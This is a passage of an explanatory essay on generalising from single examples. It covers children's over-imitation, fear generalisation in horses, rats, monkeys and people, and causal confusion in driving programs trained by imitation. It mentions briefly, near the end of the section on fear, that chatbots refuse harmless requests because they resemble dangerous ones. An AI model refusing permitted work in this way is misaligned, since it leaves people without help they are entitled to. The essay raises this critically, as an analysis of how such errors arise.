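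The type of object may account for part of this disagreement. Lyons and colleagues used unfamiliar mechanisms, and a child could plausibly be wrong about what each part did. The choice of tool may matter for the same reason. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) points out that many studies with high rates of copying used one tool for both the useless and the useful action, as Horner and Whiten did. A child who has just seen the rod fetch the reward can more easily believe that it was also doing something in the other hole.

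### The proper way to do it

Children might instead think the useless step is a convention, like clinking glasses before drinking. According to Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), a child who thinks this will expect everyone to include the step and will regard leaving it out as a mistake.

Children behave as if unnecessary steps were rules. In experiments by Keupp and others that Hoehl and colleagues review, children objected when a puppet left out the useless action, and some called it wrong. They sometimes kept objecting after the puppet had reached the goal. A child who thought the step was mechanically necessary should have been surprised by the puppet's success and had no reason to object. Children also copy more when an adult presents the actions as a customary activity than as a means to an end. They copied less when the useless action made the experimenter lose something valuable, so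 they can weigh one rule against another.

The gap experiment is a problem for this view, since a custom need not have any mechanical effect. But the children in that experiment were alone and had been told to avoid silly steps. In studies where an adult stayed in the room, children did copy actions that had no physical connection to the reward.

The presence of an adult also matters if children copy to be liked or to feel close to someone. In one study, five-year-olds saw one adult open a box with useless steps and another open it without them. One adult then left, and the other handed over the box. The children tended to use the remaining adult's method. They had just seen that the short method worked, so they can't have thought the extra steps were necessary.

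Wanting to be liked by the demonstrator doesn't explain why a child would correct a puppet, though, and people sometimes copy a demonstrator they have hardly any relationship with. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) had a stranger use a transparent puzzle box in front of people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Both children and adults copied the stranger's useless steps.

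Hoehl and colleagues conclude that social motives and beliefs about causes and customs all contribute to children's copying of unnecessary steps, but that none of them explains every case. They expect children to copy the most under social pressure, and the least when the situation directs their attention to getting the reward efficiently. This account fits most of the results, but it is easier to apply after an experiment than before one, because someone has to judge how much pressure the child felt.

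### Weighing successes against what the adult knows

In most of these experiments, the adult showed the same steps every time, so the children had no variation to learn from. In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) varied the steps between demonstrations and used a Bayesian model to work out what children should conclude.

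Suppose an adult knocks on a toy, rolls it and squeezes it, and it plays music. The adult then shakes it, rolls it and squeezes it, and it plays again. In the model, each full sequence and each shorter ending is a possible cause. That gives four candidates: knock–roll–squeeze, shake–roll–squeeze, roll–squeeze, and squeeze alone. Any combination of them might work, which makes 2⁴ = 16 hypotheses. Thirteen of these explain both successes. In twelve, at least one of the two shorter endings works, and in the other, only the two full sequences do. The model assumes that the child picks at random among the sequences that work under each hypothesis, and averages the resulting predictions, weighting each hypothesis by its probability.

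The result depends on what the child believed beforehand. Buchsbaum and colleagues assume children expect an effect to have few causes and adults not to waste effort. With the model settings that best fit the children's behaviour, a three-action sequence starts with a 31% chance of being a cause, a two-action sequence with 10% and a single action with 3%. The table shows how likely the model is to try each sequence.

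| Sequence | Both work, no prior preference | Both work, with the children's assumptions | Only the first works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock, roll, squeeze | 21% | 28% | 100% |
| Shake, roll, squeeze | 21% | 28% | 0% |
| Roll, squeeze | 29% | 34% | 0% |
| Squeeze | 29% | 9% | 0% |

If both demonstrations work, roll–squeeze is the best single guess, although nobody has performed it on its own. If the second one fails, that rules out every ending the two share, and the child should copy all three steps of the first. The EPFL robots learned only from successful demonstrations, so they had no evidence from failures.

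The researchers tested 81 preschoolers with an average age of four and a half. An adult showed them a toy, saying that it was new and that she didn't know how to make it play music. She then tried five sequences of three actions, twice each. For some children, only one full sequence worked, and it worked every time. For others, the toy played whenever a sequence ended in the same two actions, whatever the first action was. For a third group, it played after every sequence. The children's actions depended on the pattern they had seen, and some children produced shorter sequences that they had never seen performed alone.

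In a second experiment, children saw the same actions and outcomes from either an adult who claimed not to know how the toy worked or one who acted as a knowledgeable teacher. They were more likely to copy the whole sequence from the teacher. This makes sense if a teacher who knew that two actions were enough would have left out the third. As with the size principle, what a learner can infer from an example depends on how the demonstrator chose it.

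In a study by Wood, Kendal and Flynn that Hoehl and colleagues describe, five-year-olds watched videos of an adult or a child who said they did or didn't know how a box worked. The children copied more useless steps from the adult, but what the person said about knowing made no significant difference. Perhaps children of that age assume that adults know what they are doing, even when the adults say they don't.

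In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues gave 39 children and 21 capuchin monkeys a similar problem with two actions and a reward. They concluded that only the children combined what they could see of the mechanism with what the demonstrator did.

### Showing and doing

Children would be right to treat a teacher's actions differently, because people do act differently when they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled this in three steps. Someone who is only doing a task mostly chooses whatever earns the most reward. An observer works backwards from those choices to what the person must value, much like the programs that infer goals from demonstrations. A teacher anticipates the observer's reasoning and favours the path that will lead to the right conclusion:

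P(path shown | truth) ∝ P(observer infers truth | path)^α

where α is how strongly the teacher prefers informative paths.

Suppose two equally short routes lead to a goal, one over white tiles and one over orange. An observer knows the white tiles are safe but thinks the orange ones are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If orange is safe, a person who is just walking to the goal takes either route half the time. If orange is dangerous, they take the white route nine times in ten. The observer should therefore be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83% confident that orange is safe after seeing the person take the orange route, and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 36% confident after seeing them take the white one. A teacher who knows that orange is safe takes the orange route 70% of the time if α is 1, and 97% of the time if α is 4.

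Ho and colleagues had people play a game with three colours of tile. People who were only playing took efficient routes, while those who knew that someone would learn from watching them made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and even went back and forth where two safe colours met. In a simpler game with three possible goals, people approached from the direction that best ruled out the other goals in 1.82 of 3 trials when they were demonstrating, compared with 1.05 when they were only playing. A standard learning program also learned more from the demonstrations intended for teaching, even though it assumed that the people were simply doing the task.

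That program was inferring which tiles were safe. A learner that copied the teacher's movements would also copy the detours, which the teacher made only to communicate. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later wrote that such a demonstration relies on both people understanding that it is meant to convey something. Without that understanding, the learner can't use a pause or an exaggerated movement to work out which parts of a sequence are essential.

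Children in puzzle-box experiments may copy useless steps partly because of how the steps are shown to them. An adult sits down with the child and carefully does something an efficient person would skip, so the child has reason to think it is the point of the lesson. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one study five-year-olds copied about as many useless steps from an adult who never spoke to them or looked at them.

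### Across ages and cultures

Over-imitation with the transparent puzzle box increases with age, whereas it should decline if children copied useless actions only because they misunderstood the mechanism. According to the studies that Hoehl and colleagues review, children just under two copy almost none of these actions, preschoolers copy many, and adults copy nearly all of them. The trend can reverse in familiar activities such as making a sandwich, where five-year-olds copied fewer unnecessary steps than three-year-olds.

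Over-imitation also occurs outside Western cities, though not everywhere at the same age. *Neural Marker of Habituation at 5 Months of Age Associated with Deferred Imitation Performance at 12 Months* (2022) cites similar rates among children in urban Australia and San children in the Kalahari. But among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, children aged four to seven copied almost no useless steps, while adults copied about as many as Western adults. Children in Vanuatu copied more than American children when the adult presented the actions as a means to an end, but both groups copied a great deal when the adult presented them as a custom. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) found that boys copied irrelevant actions more than girls did across the cultures it compared.

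These comparisons may partly reflect how the children were tested. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, note that most studies use a puzzle box, a reward and an adult the child doesn't know. Children who usually learn from siblings or grandparents may respond differently to a stranger. Many studies also record only whether a child performed an action, so one tap counts the same as five. This scoring would miss a lot in a community where a prayer or greeting requires an exact number of repetitions in a fixed order.

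### When copying too much makes sense

Ho and colleagues describe a cook who carefully washes their hands after handling raw chicken. Buchsbaum and colleagues describe someone who wipes their hands on a paper towel before opening a jar to make a peanut butter sandwich. The washing prevents illness and the wiping is incidental, but in both cases a small child sees an adult clean their hands while making food, with no visible effect on the meal.

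In such cases, copying everything can be worthwhile. If an extra step takes three seconds and leaving out a necessary one wastes a minute, it makes sense to copy any step with more than a 5% chance of being necessary. The threshold is far lower for hand-washing, where the harm from leaving out a necessary step is serious and appears much later. With a transparent box, the chance that an extra step is necessary ought to be close to zero. But Hoehl and colleagues point out that a child who has used a remote control knows that some things work without visible contact.

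A learner can also copy everything at first and later drop the steps that turn out to be unnecessary. Keupp and colleagues list this among the main explanations of over-imitation. Whether children drop the extra steps depends on how they learn that the steps are unnecessary. In one study, five-year-olds who had learned useless steps from a friendly adult dropped those steps when a second friendly adult showed them the shorter way. They kept the extra steps if the second adult ignored them, even though the demonstration was just as informative. Children who had already worked out how to use the box for themselves were less likely to adopt the useless steps.

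## Animals frightened by a single event

A child who copies a useless step loses a few seconds. An animal that learns from an injury has more at stake, and it often has only one event to learn from. The animal scientist Temple Grandin has collected many cases of horses that seem to have learned a strange lesson from such an event.

One horse feared black cowboy hats but not white ones or baseball caps. Another flipped over while tied up, and its thick blue lead rope pulled tight across its chest. After that it was scared of a blue-handled squeegee and panicked when it saw a broom. Grandin and Johnson (2009), in *Animals Make Us Human*, suggest that the taut rope had looked like a broom handle. They think the horse had formed a category that no other horse has: long, straight things about three-quarters of an inch thick, and probably blue.

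This fear is too broad, because brooms had never hurt the horse. It may also be too narrow, because the danger was being tied to something that could pull tight, and a wide brown strap could do that without being blue or three-quarters of an inch thick. Similarly, if somebody in a black hat had mistreated the horse, it would fear every harmless person in a black hat, but not the person who mistreated it if they wore a white one.

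Grandin calls these memories "hyper-specific". The term fits even the fear that spread from ropes to brooms, because the two looked similar to the horse, although people put them in different categories. Her other cases are narrower. One horse was terrified of a riding crop in its rider's hand but didn't mind the same crop when the person holding it stood on the ground. Another feared white saddle pads unless a saddle partly covered them, but didn't fear dark pads.

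These are anecdotes. Owners consulted Grandin because their horses already had a problem, and they worked out the cause afterwards, sometimes by guessing. Nobody tested the second horse with handles of other colours and thicknesses, and nobody knows how it would have reacted to a broom before the fall. Grandin cites one experiment, in which Evelyn Hanggi rotated children's toys and found that horses recognised them in some positions but not in others. This supports the idea that a familiar object can look new to a horse, but it doesn't show what a horse learns from an accident.

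### Measuring how far a fear spreads

In the laboratory, researchers pair a harmless signal, such as a tone, with something unpleasant and then present other signals that resemble it to varying degrees. The result is a generalisation gradient, a curve showing how the learned response weakens as the signals become less like the original. The steeper the curve, the less the fear spreads to other signals.

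Norrholm, Jovanovic and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of fear-potentiated startle in the presence of auditory cues*, played 43 people a 500 Hz tone that always ended with a blast of air to the throat, and a 4,000 Hz tone that never did. The next day, they measured how strongly people blinked at a sudden noise while different tones were playing. This startle response was not significantly weaker during tones one octave above or below the original, but it was weaker during tones two or more octaves away. Even so, people could tell the tones one octave away from the original, because they expected the air blast significantly less when they heard them.

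The researchers then repeated the experiment with 34 people and a 4,000 Hz danger tone. The startle response did not spread even one octave. The musical interval was the same as before, but the gap in frequency was eight times as large. How far a fear spreads therefore depends on how the learner measures distance, which may not be how the experimenter measures it.

How widely a fear spreads also depends on whether the learner has met anything safe. In *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed some people a medium-sized circle that usually preceded a shock. Others also saw a very small or very large circle that never did. When both groups later saw circles of eleven sizes, those who had seen a safe circle expected fewer shocks overall. Grandin (1997) similarly writes in the magazine *Western Horseman* that a horse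 that falls in a trailer the first time it is loaded may fear all trailers. If it falls the 25th time, it is more likely to fear only that type of trailer, or a person it associates with the accident, because it has already learned that trailers are safe.

Gao and colleagues also asked people how they had judged the new circles. Of the 99 people in the analysis, 33 said they had gone by similarity to the dangerous circle, and 59 said they had used a linear rule, in which the danger rises or falls steadily with size. The people with a linear rule expected a shock most strongly from a circle larger than the one that had come with shocks, so a learner with that inductive bias can fear something it has never encountered more than the thing that hurt it.

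### Flat gradients and anxiety

In healthy people, fear drops steeply as a signal becomes less like the original. In people with panic disorder or generalised anxiety disorder, it drops more gradually, according to *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits*. However, *Individual differences in human fear generalization* notes that these patients also reacted more strongly to the signals overall. Part of the difference may therefore come from stronger fear in general rather than fear that spreads to more signals.

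The evidence for other groups is mixed. An early study of social anxiety disorder found more fear overall but no wider spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Overgeneralization of conditioned fear in patients with social anxiety disorder*, did find a wider spread in 26 patients. They replaced shocks with angry faces and contemptuous comments, which may suit this disorder better. *Fear conditioning and fear generalization in children and adolescents with anxiety disorders* found no clear over-generalisation in young patients. Meta-analyses cited in *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* found a modest but consistent difference between anxious and healthy people.

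A flat gradient can also have several causes. One person may never have learned which circle comes with the shock, and so expects a shock equally from all of them. Another may have learned this but mistake one circle for another. A third may see that the circles differ and still treat them alike, and only this person is willing to generalise widely.

In *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour*, Yu, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these causes. On every trial, people estimated the size of a circle and then rated how strongly they expected a painful shock, so the researchers could compare each person's expectations with both the circle's real size and the size they perceived. They ran two experiments with 40 people each. In one, a single circle preceded a shock half the time. In the other, one circle preceded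 a shock 83% of the time and a second circle never preceded one.

| | One circle | Two circles |
|---|---|---|
| Did not learn | 35% | 10% |
| Learned, but feared nearly all sizes | 5% | 7.5% |
| Fear followed the real size | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Fear followed the perceived size | 12.5% | 45% |
| Unclear | 20% | 10% |

Yu and colleagues defined over-generalising as keeping at least 70% of the learned response even for the most different circle. Only two people in one experiment and three in the other did this. The group's average curve hides how few they were, because people who learned nothing also flatten it. All the participants were volunteers, and the model used their stated expectations rather than their bodily reactions, though the tone experiment suggests that the two can differ.

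The distinction would matter for Grandin's horse too. If it mistook the broom for a rope, a clearer view might calm it. If it saw the difference and was still afraid, it would need to learn that brooms are safe. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* reports that teaching people to tell harmless signals from dangerous ones reduced needless avoidance.

### Which feature gets the blame

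When circles differ only in size, it is fairly clear which feature to blame. It is harder to tell after a real accident, because its many features all occur together, like the coffee cup and the bowl that always stood beside it.

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They then made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others a shock to the feet. Later, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the sweet taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise. Both groups had experienced the same taste, light and noise while drinking, so those features alone could not have shown them which one was responsible.

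Because the preference reversed with the punishment, the result can't be explained by rats noticing tastes more than lights, or by illness being a stronger punishment than shock. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals nevertheless rejected the paper. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Rats that were shocked learned to avoid pellets by size, while rats that were made ill learned to avoid them by taste.

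Neither experiment had control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Illness might make a rat wary of any unusual taste for a while, and shock might make it jumpy about lights and noises, even if the rat had not learned to connect the events. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but wear off within minutes or hours. They then gave rats a single experience of either the light or the taste, followed by either shock or illness. A day later they gave each rat the other punishment, so that all the rats had been both shocked and ill. On the sixth day, the rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock or a taste that had come before illness. Rats given the other two combinations showed no sign of having learned anything.

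One event was therefore enough, but only if the feature suited the harm. This bias is strong but not absolute, as researchers have since taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock under quite different conditions. The bias is useful because food is more likely than a flash of light to poison an animal. It also produces errors, as when someone catches a stomach virus and then can't stand the last thing they ate.

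### Monkeys that learned fear from videotapes

Monkeys can learn a fear by watching another monkey, without being hurt themselves. This is much closer to imitation than learning from being hurt, because the learner has to work out what in the scene the other monkey is responding to.

Susan Mineka's group had already found that most laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes quickly learned to fear them by watching a wild-reared monkey panic at one. To test whether monkeys would learn to fear anything this way, the researchers needed to show them monkeys just as frightened of something harmless. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, did this by editing videotapes. They filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the snake in the picture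 with either a smaller toy snake or silk flowers, so the frightened monkey's behaviour was identical in both versions.

Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys that had never encountered snakes or flowers each watched one of the two versions. Each monkey had twelve viewing sessions over three to four weeks, with two tapes per session. Every tape contained six one-minute scenes of a terrified monkey, so each observer saw 144 minutes of fear in total. The tapes also included short scenes in which the same monkey calmly reached over a wooden block for food.

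Before and after the viewings, the researchers placed food behind an open box, so the observer had to reach over whatever was inside. They timed each reach and counted twelve signs of distress, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. At first, both groups reached quickly over everything. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake tapes hesitated much longer over toy snakes than over blocks and showed more distress. The monkeys that had watched the flower tapes reached over flowers as readily as before.

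A second experiment with 20 other monkeys used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Half of them watched a tape of a monkey that feared the crocodile and was calm with the rabbit, and the other half saw the reverse. The first group came to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit, while the second group feared neither toy. Observers therefore had to see fear directed at the reptile, since watching a monkey fear something else did not make them afraid of it.

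The monkeys did not learn to fear the flowers, though they could probably notice and remember them. In an earlier experiment, monkeys learned about as quickly when videotaped flowers signalled a food reward as when toy snakes did. The flowers were also brighter than the snakes, at least to human eyes.

Repetition did not make up for this, although by the size principle 144 scenes of terror at flowers should be strong evidence that flowers are what matters. A learner that starts out giving a hypothesis almost no chance needs a great deal of evidence to accept it, and one that can't represent the hypothesis will never accept it. We can't tell from the experiment which of these explains the result.

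Cook and Mineka think the bias is probably inherited, since the observers had no experience of any of these objects. They acknowledge that this assumes snakes and crocodiles preyed on the monkeys' ancestors, for which there was little direct evidence. They could not say which feature of a rubber snake, which did not slither, smell or feel slimy, the monkeys recognised as dangerous. The television screen also blocked the experimenters' view, so they could not systematically record how the observers reacted to the tapes, and the last test came only two to five days after the last session. They tested the monkeys in a second apparatus too, but left out the details, partly because some of those results fell just short of significance.

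### Children and frightened faces

Human children seem less selective. In *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears*, Askew, Dunne and colleagues (2013) showed children aged 6 to 11 pictures of unfamiliar animals or flowers, some of them ten times alongside a scared face. In the first experiment, 64 children rated their fear from 0 to 4. Their average rating rose from 1.48 to 2.14 for pictures shown with scared faces, and from 1.42 to 1.69 for those shown alone. The effect was about the same for flowers as for Australian marsupials. In two further experiments, children did not learn more fear of caterpillars or snakes than of marsupials. They learned less fear of worms on some measures, which is hard to explain if children are prepared to fear slimy, legless animals.

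Children might still learn some fears faster or keep them longer. Dunne, Reynolds and Askew (2017), in *Stimulus fear relevance and the speed, magnitude, and robustness of vicariously learned fear*, tested this with 290 children in three experiments. They varied the number of pairings from 1 to 30 and repeatedly tried to undo the learning over three weeks. Children did not learn to fear marsupials faster than flowers, and their fear of snakes was no stronger or longer-lasting than their fear of marsupials.

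Adults fall somewhere in between. Dunne and colleagues describe a 1978 study by Hygge and Öhman in which adults who watched someone else's fear at first responded similarly to animals (snakes, spiders and rats) and to mushrooms, berries and flowers. Their fear of the mushrooms, berries and flowers then disappeared at once, while their fear of the animals persisted. But adults have heard about snakes all their lives, so the difference could reflect what they had been told.

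The experiments with monkeys and children are hard to compare. The monkeys had to reach over an object, whereas the children mostly answered questions or placed a toy figure on a board. Askew and colleagues also told the children that each face showed how the person had reacted to the animal or flower, so the children didn't have to work out what the person was afraid of, which was much of the problem the monkeys faced.

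### Why fear fades with distance

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that generalisation follows the same curve in every species and for every kind of stimulus. On this curve, the probability that a response carries over to a new stimulus falls exponentially, as e⁻ᵈ, where d is the psychological distance between the new stimulus and the original. The probability is 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3. Researchers usually estimate this distance by arranging stimuli on a map so that those the learner treats as similar lie close together.

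Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, derive the curve from a simple assumption. The learner supposes that the thing that hurt it belongs to a region of dangerous things, but doesn't know where that region lies or how large it is. Suppose things vary only in length, and the region is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4 units wide. A region 1 unit wide can't stretch from the original to beyond an object 1 unit away. If the region is 2 units wide, half of its possible positions include that object, and if it is 4 units wide, three-quarters do. The probability that the object is dangerous is the average:

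(0 + ½ + ¾) / 3 ≈ 42%

At 2 units the probability is 17%, and at 3 units it is 8%. Each step reduces it to half or a little less, so the curve is nearly exponential, and a suitable range of region sizes makes it exactly so. If an object 1 unit away turns out to be harmless, the learner can rule out every region that reaches it. This would explain why a safe circle, or 24 uneventful trips in a trailer, can keep a fear narrow.

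The curve has held up well outside the original experiments. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) supports it with judgments of natural images by 2,406 people. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* found it for both distance and direction from a landmark in bees searching for food, so the curve isn't specific to fear.

### When it pays to flee

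The probability of danger doesn't determine what an animal should do. It should flee when the probability multiplied by the harm is greater than the cost of fleeing. If the probability is e⁻ᵈ and fleeing costs 1, that means fleeing from everything closer than

d = ln(harm)

A harm of 10 gives a distance of 2.3, and a harm of 100 gives 4.6. At the edge of the wider range, the thing is dangerous only one time in a hundred, so an animal that flees there will almost always flee unnecessarily, but it is still right to flee. Stegmann and Gamer (2025) describe this kind of reasoning as "better safe than sorry" in *The impact of inherently aversive contexts on visuocortical processing of generalized threat*.

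An observer who sees only the flight can't tell what caused it. Suppose another animal sees things as more alike, so that the probability of harm it expects falls as e⁻⁰·⁵ᵈ. With a harm of only 10, it also flees out to d = 4.6. This animal has a wider idea of what is dangerous, while the first has more to lose. To tell them apart, an experiment has to vary how much the animal stands to lose. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* (Cameron, Schlund and Dymond, 2015) describes a game in which a farmer can take a short road to the field and risk a shock, or a long, safe road that makes a good harvest less likely. Players took the long road more often the more a circle on the screen resembled the one that signalled a shock.

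The rule can justify a wide fear, but it can't correct a fear based on the wrong features. Suppose the horse that fell judges a broom to be at a distance of 1 from the taut blue rope and a wide brown strap to be at a distance of 3, although only the strap can hurt it. With a harm of 10, the horse flees the broom and ignores the strap. With a harm of 100 it flees both, and with a harm of 2 it flees neither. No level of caution makes it fear only the strap. For that, it would have to measure similarity differently.

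Fleeing also prevents the horse from finding out that it was wrong. Grandin cites an experiment in which a rat that received a shock on first entering a passage never went in again, so it could not have discovered whether the passage had become safe. The cost rule considers only the present encounter, so it can favor wide fear even when that fear is worse for the animal over a lifetime. Suppose an object at a distance of 2 has a 13.5% chance of being dangerous, and the harm if it is dangerous is 10. Approaching it once brings an average loss of 1.35, while fleeing brings a loss of 1, so fleeing is better. But if the animal will meet the object 50 times, always fleeing brings a total loss of 50. If a single approach would show whether the object is dangerous, approaching once and then fleeing only if it is dangerous brings an average total loss of about 8.

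Most of Grandin's advice to owners helps them avoid what triggers the fear rather than correct it. She suggests keeping the horse away from long-handled tools, changing the bit, and loading the mare on the side of the trailer she accepts. She recommends good first experiences because, in her account, the brain can suppress a fear memory but can't erase it. In a laboratory experiment consistent with this, Cameron and colleagues showed people the danger circle and similar circles without any shocks, and three unexpected shocks then brought the fear back.

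### How far the comparison with imitation holds

A horse frightened once and a robot shown one demonstration have each experienced a single event with many features, and neither can tell from that event alone which features matter. An observer can find out what either has learned by changing one feature at a time, for example by showing the horse a white hat or by moving the bowl away from the coffee cup in the robot's task.

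Cameron and colleagues provide some evidence that copied actions spread to similar situations in the same way as fears. All 54 people in their experiment first learned from shocks that a circle of one size was dangerous. Half then read how to cancel the shock with a mouse click, and half watched a four-minute film of a man doing it. Both groups also clicked on circles of similar sizes, but less often the less similar they were. The people who watched the film learned the action from it, but they had already learned from their own shocks when it was needed.

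An imitator usually has to learn both what to respond to and how to respond from a demonstration. An animal in pain learns that something was bad, and it already knows how to run away. A demonstration shows an action that worked, but not what would have gone wrong otherwise. Even Cook and Mineka's monkeys had to learn only what to be afraid of, not how to grimace or retreat. Gradients of fear therefore reveal a good deal about where a learner will apply a response, but nothing about which parts of a new movement it should copy.

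The case for wide fear also depends on a missed danger being far worse than a false alarm. Behavioural cloning usually has no such imbalance, because it counts an error of 2 cm the same whether the cup still lands on the saucer or falls to the floor. When such a policy generalises widely, its training has not taken harm into account, so the argument for wide fear does not justify it. Chatbots that refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones are a closer parallel.

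The rats' bias about food probably suits the dangers their ancestors faced, and the same may be true of the monkeys' bias about snakes. A robot has no comparable history to fit its bias to the kitchen where it will work. Inherited biases also fail when the dangers are new. Cook and Mineka note that people rarely develop phobias of guns, knives or electrical outlets, though these are at least as likely as snakes to be involved in a frightening event.

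A horse's mistaken fear is also harder to notice than a robot's error. A robot that reaches for the wrong place because someone moved the bowl misses the cup, and anyone watching can see that something is wrong. A horse that avoids brooms stays unhurt whether or not brooms are dangerous.

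## A driving program that brakes when the brake light is on

Engineers can see that a robot reaches for the wrong place only once it starts to act. Before that, they usually check how well its policy predicts the demonstrator's actions in held-out demonstrations, which are recordings left out of training. A policy that relies on the wrong feature can easily pass this check.

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this with a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The program's camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. A second program of the same design, with the dashboard masked out of its image,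 learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

A made-up example shows why training can favour the light. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds. The driver is then braking in 30 of the 600 frames each minute. The light shows what the driver was doing one frame earlier, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only twice a minute, when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops. The rule is right 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.5% for a program that brakes for pedestrians but overlooks them in three of the 30 braking frames.

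On the road, the first program never brakes, because it brakes only when the brake light is on, and the light comes on only when it brakes. The second program brakes at most a few tenths of a second late.

### Why more information can hurt

Most actions leave traces in what the learner observes next. Braking switches on a light, lowers the speed and changes how far the scene moves between two frames. Since people usually keep doing what they were just doing, these traces predict the next action very well. The traces in the recordings come from a competent driver's decisions, but they come from the program's own decisions, including bad ones, once it is driving.

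Causal confusion means treating something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action as its cause. De Haan and colleagues also call it causal misidentification, and say its telltale symptom is that a policy with access to more information performs worse when it acts.

To find out whether the light causes the driver to brake, an experimenter would have to intervene on the light. Intervening on a feature means setting its value, regardless of what it would otherwise have been, and observing what changes. The experimenter could switch the bulb on and off at random and watch the driver. Statisticians write p(brake | light on) for the probability of braking when the light happens to be on, and p(brake | do(light on)) for the probability when someone has switched it on. In the example above, the first probability is 29 out of 30, or 97%. The second is 5%, the driver's usual rate of braking,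 because the driver ignores the light.

Recordings alone may not reveal this difference. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard statistical test on MountainCar, a simple game in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The expert's action depended on the car's position and velocity, and the researchers added the previous action as a third feature. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the previous action carried 0.654 bits, more than one of the causes. The test then measures how much information each feature adds when the previous state and action are already known. All three figures fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the features was a cause. The test fails because position and velocity follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they can't add any information.

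### Giving the learner its previous action

The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues ran experiments with the same structure on MountainCar, the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, and a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. In one version of each task, the policy's input included the previous action, either as an extra number or as a small digit on the screen. In the other version, the extra number was random noise, or the screen had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

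Policies that did not receive the previous action as input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that received it needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower.

The researchers planted that clue on purpose. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) studied a more natural case in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They trained programs to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, using 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system. The programs saw the road ahead and an overhead view of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and chose among nine combinations of steering and speed. In some versions, the overhead view also showed the car's own recent positions. The team then let each program drive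 in eight new places, and the game's driver took over whenever the car got stuck.

| | Prediction error | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Wang and colleagues call the first column perplexity, but it is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the expert's action. A value of 0.834 corresponds to a typical probability of 43%, and 0.989 to 37%. The program with history therefore predicted the expert better, but drove only about half as far before it needed help. History had the same effect when the overhead view always had north at the top, improving the prediction error from 0.969 to 0.853 but cutting the distance from 235.85 to 96.70.

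These figures are rough because the intervention and collision rates varied widely and the columns aren't quite consistent. If the distances are in metres, one intervention every 269 metres would be 0.37 per 100 metres, not 1.30. But the program without history did better on every measure of actual driving.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting the expert's data. But overfitting normally makes a policy worse at predicting held-out demonstrations, and here the predictions improved. As with the bowl that never moved, a low error on held-out demonstrations doesn't show that the policy has copied the right features.

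### Searching for the right features

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that treats the problem as a choice among subsets of features, as in the example of the cup with ten features. MountainCar has only eight subsets, but a game screen summarised in 30 numbers has over a billion.

Training a separate policy for each subset would take far too long, so one network learns them all. For every training example, the program picks a random subset and sets all the other features to zero. The network also receives a list of which features are switched on:

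π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X holds the features, G is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two item by item. After training, changing G changes the policy. In MountainCar, G = (1, 1, 0) gives a policy that uses position and velocity and ignores the previous action.

Several of these policies may fit the demonstrations about equally well, so the program needs new evidence to choose between them, which it can get by asking the expert. The program acts using a mixture of the policies, collects the situations it reaches, and asks about those where the policies disagree most. For the car, a useful question would be what to do when a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off. Policies that rely on the light would drive on and those that rely on the pedestrian would brake, so the expert's answer would rule out one group. Asking about an empty road with the light off would not help,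 because both groups would drive on.

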